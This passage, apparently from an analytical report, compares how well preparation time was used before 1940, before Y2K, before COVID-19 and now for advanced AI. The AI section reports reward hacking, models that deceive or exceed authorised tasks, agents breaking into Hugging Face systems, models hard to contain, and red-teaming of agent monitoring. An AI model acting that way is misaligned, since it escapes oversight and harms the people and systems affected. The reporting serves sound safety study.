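All of this could be hindsight, since historians know who won in 1940 and may look for virtues in the winners and faults in the losers. Before the campaign, many people thought the French army was the best in Europe, according to History of War's *The Seeds of Disaster*. If France had held out, historians might now praise the methodical battle for its caution.

The best way to limit hindsight when judging how armed forces prepared is to rely on evidence from before the fighting. The RAF knew its interception rates in 1931 and its Biggin Hill results in 1937, and anyone with access to the French budget could have seen how little went on communications. Even so, hindsight makes German preparation look better than it was. German committees studied how to win battles, and the army prepared for them very well. By a broader standard this was the wrong problem,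 because no amount of tactical skill would have enabled Germany to win a long war against Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States together.

Luck is a stronger objection in Britain's case. DeGering thinks the Luftwaffe, the German air force, might have won control of the air over south-east England if it had kept attacking RAF airfields instead of switching to London and the aircraft factories. The Luftwaffe had never seriously prepared for a long-range bombing campaign against Britain, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation*. The historian John Ferris, however, considers the battle a walk-over for the British. They disagree about how close Britain came to losing, but the verdict on its preparation is the same either way, because nobody could have built the radar chain and trained its staff after June 1940.

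For France, the most serious challenge comes from the historian Ernest May's *Strange Victory* (2000). May argues that France and its allies were strong enough to win in 1940 and lost because their leaders misjudged where the attack would come. They sent their best mobile troops into Belgium and the Netherlands, while the main German force came through the wooded hills of the Ardennes to the south. German planners had tested this attack in war games, with an intelligence officer playing the French commander, and concluded that the French would react slowly. French intelligence officers had collected signs of the real plan, but nobody had the job of working out what these meant for French strategy.

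If May is right, a few months of poor judgement mattered more than twenty years of doctrine. But the German war games were also a rehearsal, and they relied on the slowness that French doctrine had produced. German troops crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later. The misjudgement explains why France was in trouble on 13 May, but much of its failure to recover was probably due to the methodical battle, which left commanders unable to move reserves and issue new orders fast enough.

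## The year 2000 problem and pandemic planning

The Second World War showed which armed forces had prepared well. Civil preparation is rarely tested so clearly, because a prevented disaster is invisible and the money spent preventing it can look wasted. Before 1 January 2000 the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers, and then almost nothing went wrong. Before 2020 governments spent years planning for a pandemic, but the two countries that experts had ranked as best prepared were among the worst hit in the first months of COVID-19. People still disagree about how much credit or blame the preparation deserves in each case.

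### Two-digit years and a fixed date

In the 1960s and 1970s programmers often stored only the last two digits of a year, because memory was expensive and they expected others to replace their programs long before 2000. A computer that reads 00 as 1900 gets ages, expiry dates and interest payments wrong. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes a 104-year-old American, born in 1888, who was invited in 1992 to join a class for four-year-olds, because 92 minus 88 is 4. Thomas led the accounting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem.

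Everyone knew the date, so managers could plan backwards from it. The Australian Treasury pointed out at the time that few economic disturbances allow this, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. But many systems had an earlier deadline because they handled future dates, just as long-lived secrets bring forward the deadline in Mosca's rule. A card reader has to accept expiry dates several years ahead, so a faulty one failed as soon as a customer presented a card expiring in 2000. Visa found that a tenth of its card machines could not handle such cards, and asked banks to stop issuing them for a while.

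Most organisations wasted the early years. Umpleby (2001) writes in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* that nearly all programmers knew about the problem and that organisations could have made the repairs during normal upgrades, but most waited until the late 1990s. In a British survey from May 1995, 70 percent of computing managers were fully aware of the problem, but 15 percent of senior managers were. Only 8 percent of organisations had done a full audit. The New York Stock Exchange started early, and the work took seven years.

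### Costs, laws and failures

Brown and Campbell (1999), in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, estimated for the US Commerce Department that Americans would spend about $100 billion on repairs, or $365 per resident. The federal government's share was about $8.5 billion. Worldwide estimates are much rougher. John Koskinen, who ran President Clinton's council on the problem, arrived at $200 billion by assuming that America had spent about half the total, as he explained in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000). The highest common figure, $500 billion, came from a Newsweek journalist, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

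In October 1998 Congress limited the liability of companies that shared information about the problem in good faith, and in July 1999 it passed a law discouraging frivolous lawsuits. Koskinen's council set up more than 20 working groups in which federal agencies and trade associations exchanged what they had learned. By 1997 most audit firms had warned clients that they couldn't approve accounts without proof that critical systems would keep working. In December 1998 the United Nations brought together officials from about 120 countries. Koskinen recalled that half of them weren't sure what the problem meant. Six months later more than 170 countries sent delegates, and nearly all had begun serious work.

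Organisations reported hundreds of failures after midnight on 31 December 1999 and fixed most of them quickly. Umpleby reports that 80 percent of the failures were insignificant, 16 percent briefly interrupted a service and 4 percent interrupted one significantly. A botched repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. One of the worst failures, which took longer to notice, was in a laboratory system used by nine British hospitals. From January 2000 it miscalculated women's dates of birth, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

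### Whether the money was wasted

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued before 2000 that governments were exaggerating the danger. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) concludes that most of the spending was wasted, chiefly because those who did little fared as well as those who did a lot. Italy's official committee first met in February 1999, and a British task force told travellers to stay away, but Italy had no serious trouble. In the United States, about 1.5 million small firms had not prepared, according to Hoover (2000) in *Most small businesses win their Y2K gamble*, but on the first working day of 2000 the government's help centre for small businesses received about 40 calls, roughly the same as on the days before.

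Quiggin would have repaired in advance only the few systems that could not be allowed to stop. For everything else he recommends "fix on failure", dealing with faults as they appear. He thinks this was clearly the right policy by the middle of 1999. The consulting firm Gartner had expected 35 percent of failures to come during 1999, but no critical system had failed, so he reasons that the best estimate for 2000 was also no critical failures.

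That inference is too confident. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 was three, there would still have been a 5 percent chance of seeing none, and Gartner's proportions would imply five or six in 2000. A quiet 1999 made a general collapse very unlikely, but it did not rule out a few serious failures. Many of the systems that came through 1999 safely had also already been repaired, so their success is weak evidence about the unrepaired ones.

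The main reply to Quiggin is that countries such as Italy benefited from other people's repairs. Umpleby notes that only six to eight companies made the control systems that run power grids, pipelines and water networks, so a repair by one of them could help customers everywhere. Multinational companies also worked with the local utilities they relied on. When Italy's coordinator began asking the main utilities about their progress, they told him, "It's been fixed." Apparently nobody had told the government. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* also credits software patches that suppliers distributed worldwide.

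Those who started late also paid less. In 1996 engineers expected repairs to cost $1 to $2 per line of code, but automated tools cut the price to a few cents. Low spending in 1999 could therefore buy a good deal of work, and Italy's spending was not especially low. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations and World Bank helped set up, compared countries by their spending per telephone line, a rough proxy for the number of computer systems. Thomas gives the figures for three of these countries.

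| Country | Spending in 1999 | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | About $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

Quiggin reasonably replies that if a country could rely on repairs made elsewhere, Australia should have done so too, instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion. But not every country could have done this, since somebody had to find out which equipment was at risk. Koskinen gives the example of lifts, which many people expected to fail until about a year of testing showed that they were safe. After that, nobody else needed to worry about them. At the end of 1998, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips built into machines to fail. Tests in late 1999 put the figure at 0.001 percent. With 30 to 50 billion chips in use, this cut the expected number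 of failures from around a billion to a few hundred thousand.

Waiting for systems to fail before fixing them would also have been a poor plan for the largest ones. American federal agencies began coordinated repairs in 1995 and were still working on them in the middle of 1999. A bank with millions of lines of faulty code could not have repaired it all in the first week of January 2000. For such systems, the preparation in the late 1990s was time well spent.

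### What evidence could settle the dispute

Both sides would have repaired critical systems first, so their disagreement is about how much of the remaining work was worth doing. Settling it requires knowing which systems would have failed without repair and how long each failure would have lasted.

Tests that companies ran before making repairs are good evidence about which systems would have failed. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 used dates, and only about three of those had a fault, but Kraft treated all its controllers as critical because it would have to stop a production line it could not monitor. Engineers at a Chrysler car plant set the clocks to 31 December 1999 and found that the security system would not let anyone in or out. In a similar test at a Swedish nuclear plant, the computers shut down the reactor. These tests support Quiggin's view that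 few devices were vulnerable, and his opponents' view that some of those few mattered a great deal.

There is much less evidence on how long the failures would have lasted. Researchers could have run unrepaired copies of old programs past the date and timed engineers as they fixed them, or compared similar firms that used the same suppliers but spent different amounts, but hardly anyone tried. A report on the US Air Force from the National Academies Press notes that little analysis followed the event, which people outside computing had dismissed as a hoax. Australia's official account of its repairs was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

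The total bill is also higher than the true cost, because some of the money bought new equipment. Koskinen thought that federal agencies had replaced old systems in 20 to 25 percent of cases, many of which would have needed replacing soon anyway. On the available evidence, the repairs to banks, payrolls and telephone networks were justified, and a large but unknown part of the rest was not. Quiggin looks back after 25 years in *Y2K* and finds that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

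### The countries ranked best prepared for a pandemic

The warnings about pandemics were just as public. New coronaviruses had already caused deadly outbreaks of SARS from 2002 and MERS from 2012, and in September 2019 a board set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. The next month, American and British institutions published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks and ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second.

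The ranking soon looked like a poor guide to how countries would fare. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* notes that by June 2020 the United States, Britain, Sweden and Brazil were among the countries hit hardest, while Vietnam and New Zealand had done much better than their scores implied. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared scores with deaths per million people up to July 2020 and found a weak positive correlation of 0.31, meaning that countries rated as better prepared tended to have more deaths.

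Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the relationship reversed during the pandemic in the larger EU countries and Britain. Early on, higher scores went with higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55). Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute most of the early pattern to misclassified deaths, older populations and epidemics that began sooner in rich countries.

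Undercounting alone can reverse a comparison. If two countries each lose 1,000 people to a disease, and one records 90 percent of the deaths while the other records 30 percent, the country with the better laboratories appears to have had three times as many deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrects for undercounting and then for age, after allowing for differences in income. The table shows the results 300 days after each country's first case. A ratio below 1 means that countries with higher preparedness scores had fewer deaths.

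| Deaths counted | Ratio of death rates for each extra 10 percent on the index | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Corrected for undercounting | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Corrected for undercounting and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

The corrected figures suggest that preparedness helped, but the last range extends to 1.00, which would mean no effect, and the correction depends on estimates of unrecorded deaths. Individual countries can also differ widely from the average benefit of about 10 percent. A high score shows that a country has laboratories, plans and trained staff, but its leaders may not use them quickly, and the United States did badly for a country that ranked first.

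### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015 a South Korean businessman came home from the Middle East with MERS and visited several clinics and hospitals before doctors identified the disease. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. Health officials had too few tests and investigators, and for weeks they refused to name the hospitals where people had caught the virus.

The government changed the law within months. Investigators gained the power to collect phone location data, card payment records and security camera footage, and officials had to tell the public where infected people had been. Another change let regulators approve a test in an emergency before its maker had completed the usual trials. In December 2019, by coincidence, disease control officials rehearsed their response to a family returning from China with an unknown pneumonia.

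South Korea confirmed its first Covid case on 20 January 2020. A week later, when the country had only four known cases, officials called test makers to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station and promised fast approval. They approved the first test on 4 February, and by the end of the month laboratories could process more than 10,000 samples a day. The United States found its first case at almost the same time, but its disease control agency sent out faulty test kits, and until 29 February regulators required laboratories to get approval before using their own tests.

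By the end of 2020 South Korea had recorded about 900 Covid deaths, or 18 per million people, while Britain had recorded more than 1,000 per million. Undercounting cannot explain a gap that large, but the reforms after MERS do not explain all of it. Japan, which had no MERS outbreak and tested far fewer people, recorded fewer than 30 deaths per million that year. Mask-wearing, border controls and the public's behaviour probably mattered in both South Korea and Japan. The reforms also reduced privacy. Early public alerts gave so much detail that neighbours could work out who was ill, and South Korea's human rights commission objected.

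The clearest effect of the reforms was faster testing. No government could have rewritten its approval rules, tested them and built trust with manufacturers in the two weeks after its first case, so the preparation time was used well.

### Britain's plan for influenza

In October 2016 about 950 British officials, doctors and emergency planners took part in Exercise Cygnus. Over three days they acted out the seventh week of an imaginary influenza pandemic that could infect half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. According to the official report, Britain's plans were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The report contained 22 recommendations, of which the government had completed only eight by June 2020. Officials had put much of the work aside to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Ministers did not publish the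 report until October 2020.

Exercise Alice, an earlier and smaller exercise, was closer to what happened in 2020. In February 2016 health officials worked through a simulated outbreak of MERS and asked for a briefing on South Korea's experience and how it might apply to Britain. Little changed as a result. In March 2020 Britain stopped testing most people with symptoms outside hospitals because it had too little testing capacity.

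In the first report of Britain's Covid inquiry, published in July 2024, the former judge Heather Hallett concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Planners assumed that a new virus would inevitably spread, so they focused on treating the sick and managing deaths, and gave little thought to preventing infection through mass testing, tracing or quarantine. Hallett also criticised the complicated network of responsible bodies, and advisers who rarely challenged one another.

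Britain's decision to plan for influenza first was reasonable, since the disease had caused four pandemics in the previous hundred years or so. But it was unreasonable to plan for almost nothing else, because SARS and MERS had shown what a coronavirus could do and Exercise Alice had revealed several of the gaps. Britain did use some of its time well. Officials had drafted an emergency law after Cygnus, and Parliament passed a version of it in March 2020. Public money had also funded research at Oxford on a MERS vaccine, and the Oxford team used the same method for its Covid vaccine.

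### Known dates and divided responsibility

The year 2000 problem was much easier to prepare for than a pandemic. Engineers could move a computer's clock forward and see what broke, but pandemic planners could not run a similar test with a virus that did not yet exist. Each faulty system also had an owner with the authority to fix it and money to lose if it failed. Umpleby reports that repairs usually cost less than one percent of an organisation's operating revenue, so managers could often pay first and adjust their budgets later. No single body can prepare a country for a pandemic, because hospitals, care homes, laboratories, regulators, schools and border officials each control part of the response. The benefits of one country's early warning also go mostly to other countries.

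Whether the date is known also affects who gets the blame. Quiggin argues that managers in 1999 spent too much because they would probably be sued or fired if their systems failed, but would not be punished for overspending. Koskinen made a similar point in defense of the spending, saying that no company boss could have told customers after a failure, "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right."

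Pandemics create the opposite incentive. Suppose a disaster that would cost 100 units has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, and a programme costing 1 unit a year would prevent it. The programme saves 2 units a year on average, twice its price. But there is a 92 percent chance that no disaster would have happened during a four-year term even without the programme, so a government that pays for it will probably see no benefit. A government that cancels it will probably leave office before anyone notices. A lack of visible results can therefore lead to too much spending before a fixed date and too little when nobody knows the date.

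One way to judge preparation before a disaster is to measure how many days a country needs to approve a test, or how many samples its laboratories can process. South Korea could have measured both in 2019. The Global Health Security Index relied mostly on published plans and laws, which are easier to collect but are a weaker measure of speed.

### Preparing for the next pandemic

Governments have since made several of the changes that Covid showed they needed. South Korea turned its disease control centre into a more independent agency in September 2020. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a plan to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The first approved Covid vaccine had gone into general use in December 2020, about 330 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The World Bank opened a Pandemic Fund in 2022 to pay for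 laboratories, surveillance and trained staff in poorer countries. Hallett recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and in autumn 2025 Britain held one called Exercise Pegasus, based on an imaginary enterovirus instead of influenza.

International rules have changed more slowly. Amended health regulations took effect in September 2025 and created a new alert level, the "pandemic emergency". In May 2025 members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement, but it can take effect only after they adopt an annex on sharing virus samples and the vaccines that come from them, and 60 countries ratify the agreement.

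The United States has moved in the opposite direction. It rejected the amended regulations and, in January 2026, left the World Health Organization. In August 2025 its health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines using mRNA, the method behind two of the most widely used Covid vaccines. A later government could restore the money in one budget, but rebuilding the research teams would take much longer.

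## How the present period is being used

Researchers began to prepare for modern AI systems around 2016, six years before ChatGPT. The largest effects that people forecast, on jobs, output and political power, have not arrived, so it is too early to judge whether the whole period has been used well or wasted. But chatbots, AI agents that break into computers and AI-written proofs have arrived, and it is possible to check what preparations were ready for each.

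### Safety research before ChatGPT

In 2016 Chris Olah, Dario Amodei (who now runs Anthropic) and four other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate five ways a learning machine could go wrong. Two of them are central problems for today's models. A machine can earn a high score without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might cover its eyes. And people cannot check everything a machine does, so it has to learn from a limited number of human judgements. A third problem, how to let a robot explore without breaking things, has mattered less so far because chatbots learn mostly from text.

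In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a partial answer to the shortage of human judgement. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. From many such choices a program learned to predict how much reward each piece of behaviour deserved, using this rule:

probability that the person prefers clip 1 = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

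Here R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips. If the totals are 2 and 1, the program predicts a 73 percent chance that the person will choose the first clip, and it adjusts its predictions when the person's choices don't match. Meanwhile, the robot practises whatever earns the highest predicted reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a goal that is hard to write as a formula, from about 900 comparisons that took one person less than an hour.

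OpenAI later replaced the clips with pairs of written answers. By 2022 the method could turn a model that only continued text into one that followed instructions, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. This is the clearest case of the field using its early years, since the method took about five years to mature and was ready when companies began selling chatbots to the public. But the method also made the chatbots worth buying, so it probably brought on the boom sooner and left safety researchers less time to prepare.

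The method's main weakness was already visible in the 2017 research, where a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only seemed to be holding it. Researchers have not solved this problem. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that, as training goes on, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for.

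The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, had less success. Its researchers studied the mathematics of an ideal reasoner, and in 2016 they published logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Companies that train large models have made little use of it. In 2020 the institute reported that another line of research begun in 2017 had largely failed, and it later turned to persuading governments and the public. Its theory may still prove useful, particularly now that AI can do much of the mathematics.

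The two groups probably fared differently because only one had something to practise on, while the other had no ideal reasoner to experiment with. Christiano and colleagues could test their method on simulated robots and video games years before anyone had a useful chatbot, much as the controllers at Biggin Hill rehearsed without radar. Olah and others studied the inner workings of image-recognition models, and researchers now apply descendants of those methods to language models.

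In 2023 Buck Shlegeris divided AI safety research into three phases. The early game, when few outsiders took an interest in AI, had just ended. In the midgame, AI would attract wide interest, but companies would not yet expect their next models to transform the world, and most safety research would be practice for later. In the endgame, companies would knowingly be building such models, and researchers could no longer count on having time to invent new methods, unless AI did most of the work. Shlegeris planned on four years of midgame and three of endgame, though he thought the midgame would probably last longer.

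On his plan the midgame ends in 2027, but it may already be over, judging by what Anthropic has told investors about its own acceleration. If so, companies will have to rely mostly on the safety methods they have now, or on whatever AI can invent for them in time.

### The European law and the American accord

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. The draft sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict duties for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. It had no separate rules for a general model that could do all of these things, so negotiators added some after the release.

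The amendment that postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of them would have applied. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal change to the Act since its adoption. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the old and new dates for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and the law firm Cobalt gives the date for AI built into regulated products.

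| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of the Act | June 2024 | 3 years 2 months |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Duties for high-risk uses, original date | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| Duties for high-risk uses, new date | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Duties for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, new date | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

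The lead time for the main duties is therefore more than six and a half years, longer than for any of the British military projects of the 1930s described earlier. Ord gives a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by the end of 2029. For a law with the same lead time to be working by then, the Commission would have had to propose it by about May 2023.

Agreeing on the text took about half of the time. Cobalt explains that the rest was too short because the technical standards, the system for checking products and the Commission's own guidelines were still unfinished. Officials had known since 2021 that companies would need all three, so by this report's test they wasted some of the time. In their defence, the technology kept changing while engineers were trying to write standards for it. The early start also had an unplanned benefit, because Europe already had a bill that negotiators could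 amend when chatbots arrived.

The same amendment included a narrower rule that took less time, a ban on apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and the ban began to apply about a year later, on 2 December 2026. Companies don't need a technical standard to know that they must not sell such an app.

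The United States relies mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It added no legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In November Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

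An accord takes much less time to put in place than a law, and OpenAI cited this one seven weeks later when it let in outside assessors. But the accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. Some states have gone to court instead. In November California sued OpenAI, whose agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can punish a company and deter others, but only after something has gone wrong.

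### Outside evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have used outside testers for years, mostly by giving them a finished model to examine. Bengio and colleagues warn that such testing has become less reliable, because models can more often tell a test from real use and might hide a dangerous ability. Evaluators working inside a company can also look at how it trained the model and what the model did there. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and on 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access".

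Agreeing on the details took longer. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". Two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed this account of its talks, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact only confidential information.

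Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced ten days later that METR had begun to work inside the company. Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a similar arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. The table combines the terms in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the quotations from OpenAI's announcement in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

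| Evaluator | Scale | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access like that of the company's own risk team | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can make narrow redactions but cannot veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Lowest of three levels of access | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
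| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models work against their developers | Can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it separately |
| METR at OpenAI | One training run at first | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot tell the public its results on internal-only models |
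| Goodfire at OpenAI | No fixed length announced | Models' inner workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's terms come much closer to Altman's promise than OpenAI's do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor at OpenAI could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Both companies still choose their evaluators.

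Even short visits have been useful. In the summer of 2026, two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. METR reported in October, in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. No technical obstacle prevented an outsider from asking about this in 2024, so companies that waited for a break-in before letting outsiders in wasted time.

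### A shelved model and doubts among staff

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

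OpenAI had the tests and was willing to act on them when it needed to, which is good evidence that a company can restrain itself. It is weaker evidence that a company would hold back its best model for a year while competitors sold theirs, because the pressure would be much greater. OpenAI's delay lasted only a month or two, and OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself.

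On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Internal tests had shown that some of these models were hard to contain or control. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training. Staff were discussing whether to use future models only internally, but Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

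That reply exposes a gap in what companies have prepared. By Bengio and colleagues' count, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI in 2025, but checks before release don't cover models that a company never releases. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complains that Anthropic's second, weaker framework has no binding rules on internal use. He also objects that in its main policy Anthropic no longer promises to slow down or stop, whatever competitors do, when it cannot show that the risks are under control.

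According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered Calvin by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made. The company had backed California's AI safety law, filtered biological questions very strictly and delayed its Mythos model. These steps show that Anthropic will give something up for safety, but they don't address Calvin's complaint that the company remains free to decide each time how much to give up.

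### Software flaws that AI finds faster than people fix them

By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. In October, Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* that Microsoft had fixed more than 1,400 flaws that month, more than in any full year before 2026.

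Attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, and that share has hardly changed. Even if it holds, they will exploit about 1,400 of the first 100,000 flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025.

Repairs have not kept up with the flaws that AI is finding in software. VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its AI and counted 217 that Anthropic had marked as fixed and 4,866 more that it had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent. The gap is very large, though VulnCheck was a critical reviewer and some of the reports may be too recent to judge.

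Faster searching can make such a gap worse. Suppose a small team can fix 20 flaws a month and receives 10 reports, so it has no backlog. If AI raises the reports to 100 a month, the team has 480 unfixed flaws after six months. Doubling its speed would still leave 360. Sorting the reports by danger would help more, since attackers use so few of the flaws. AI that writes reliable fixes would also help more.

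In October two critical flaws became public in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. PHP's developers issued emergency fixes on 21 October, but word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would strike before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported large-scale attacks, according to SC Media UK.

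Researchers reported these two flaws before any known criminal use, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that defenders can gain from a tool that finds flaws. PHP also had developers who could produce a fix quickly. Much of the software on Anthropic's list evidently does not.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and says good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them, according to CyberScoop. Many organisations had not adopted existing defences. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 breach reports in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. These organisations had years of warning about ordinary hacking, but the slow diffusion that is supposed to give everyone time to adapt also slowed the spread of protection.

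### A conference changes its rules

Theoretical computer scientists adapted much faster. STOC, one of their leading conferences, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. When its organisers planned the 2027 meeting, people could already use AI to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. ICLR, a machine learning conference, had just received 60,000 submissions, up from 20,000 a year earlier. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* forecast 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules.

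The 99 members of the programme committee considered many ideas and voted for five. Each author may submit at most five papers. Authors must give their names, which STOC still hid from reviewers in 2026. The papers are public, so reviewers can use AI on them without breaching confidentiality. At least one author must explain the work in a video, which the STOC call for papers sets at 20 to 30 minutes. Everyone may use AI if they disclose it.

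The conference received 1,665 submissions, slightly above the top of the forecast range and more than double the earlier number. Nobody knows how many it would have received without the limit. At 25 minutes each, watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours per committee member. That is manageable if reviewers use the videos mainly for doubtful papers, as the committee suggests. It is less clear that a video shows an author understands a proof, since a person can rehearse an explanation. The committee calls the rules experiments and intends to revise them.

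The committee could move quickly because it needed approval only from the conference's steering body and can drop a bad rule the following year, which is very close to what Collingridge recommended. It also had recent figures from other conferences, so it was reacting to a change that had already begun. Reacting was enough because the problem does limited damage in its first year.

### Two readings of the same record

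Someone who expects a slow transition can see these events as healthy adaptation. Europe postponed a deadline when its standards were not ready, instead of enforcing rules that companies could not follow. OpenAI held back a model that failed its tests, and programmers repaired PHP before anyone reported mass attacks. Bengio and colleagues describe the choice of when to act as an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can lock in measures that don't work and waiting can leave people exposed. On this reading, institutions waited until they understood the problem and then acted fairly promptly.

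People who think time is running out can answer that the prompt responses came from bodies that could decide almost alone, such as one conference committee or one company. Work that depends on thousands of organisations, such as repairing software or writing European standards, is late. These tasks also take the longest, so they needed to start earliest.

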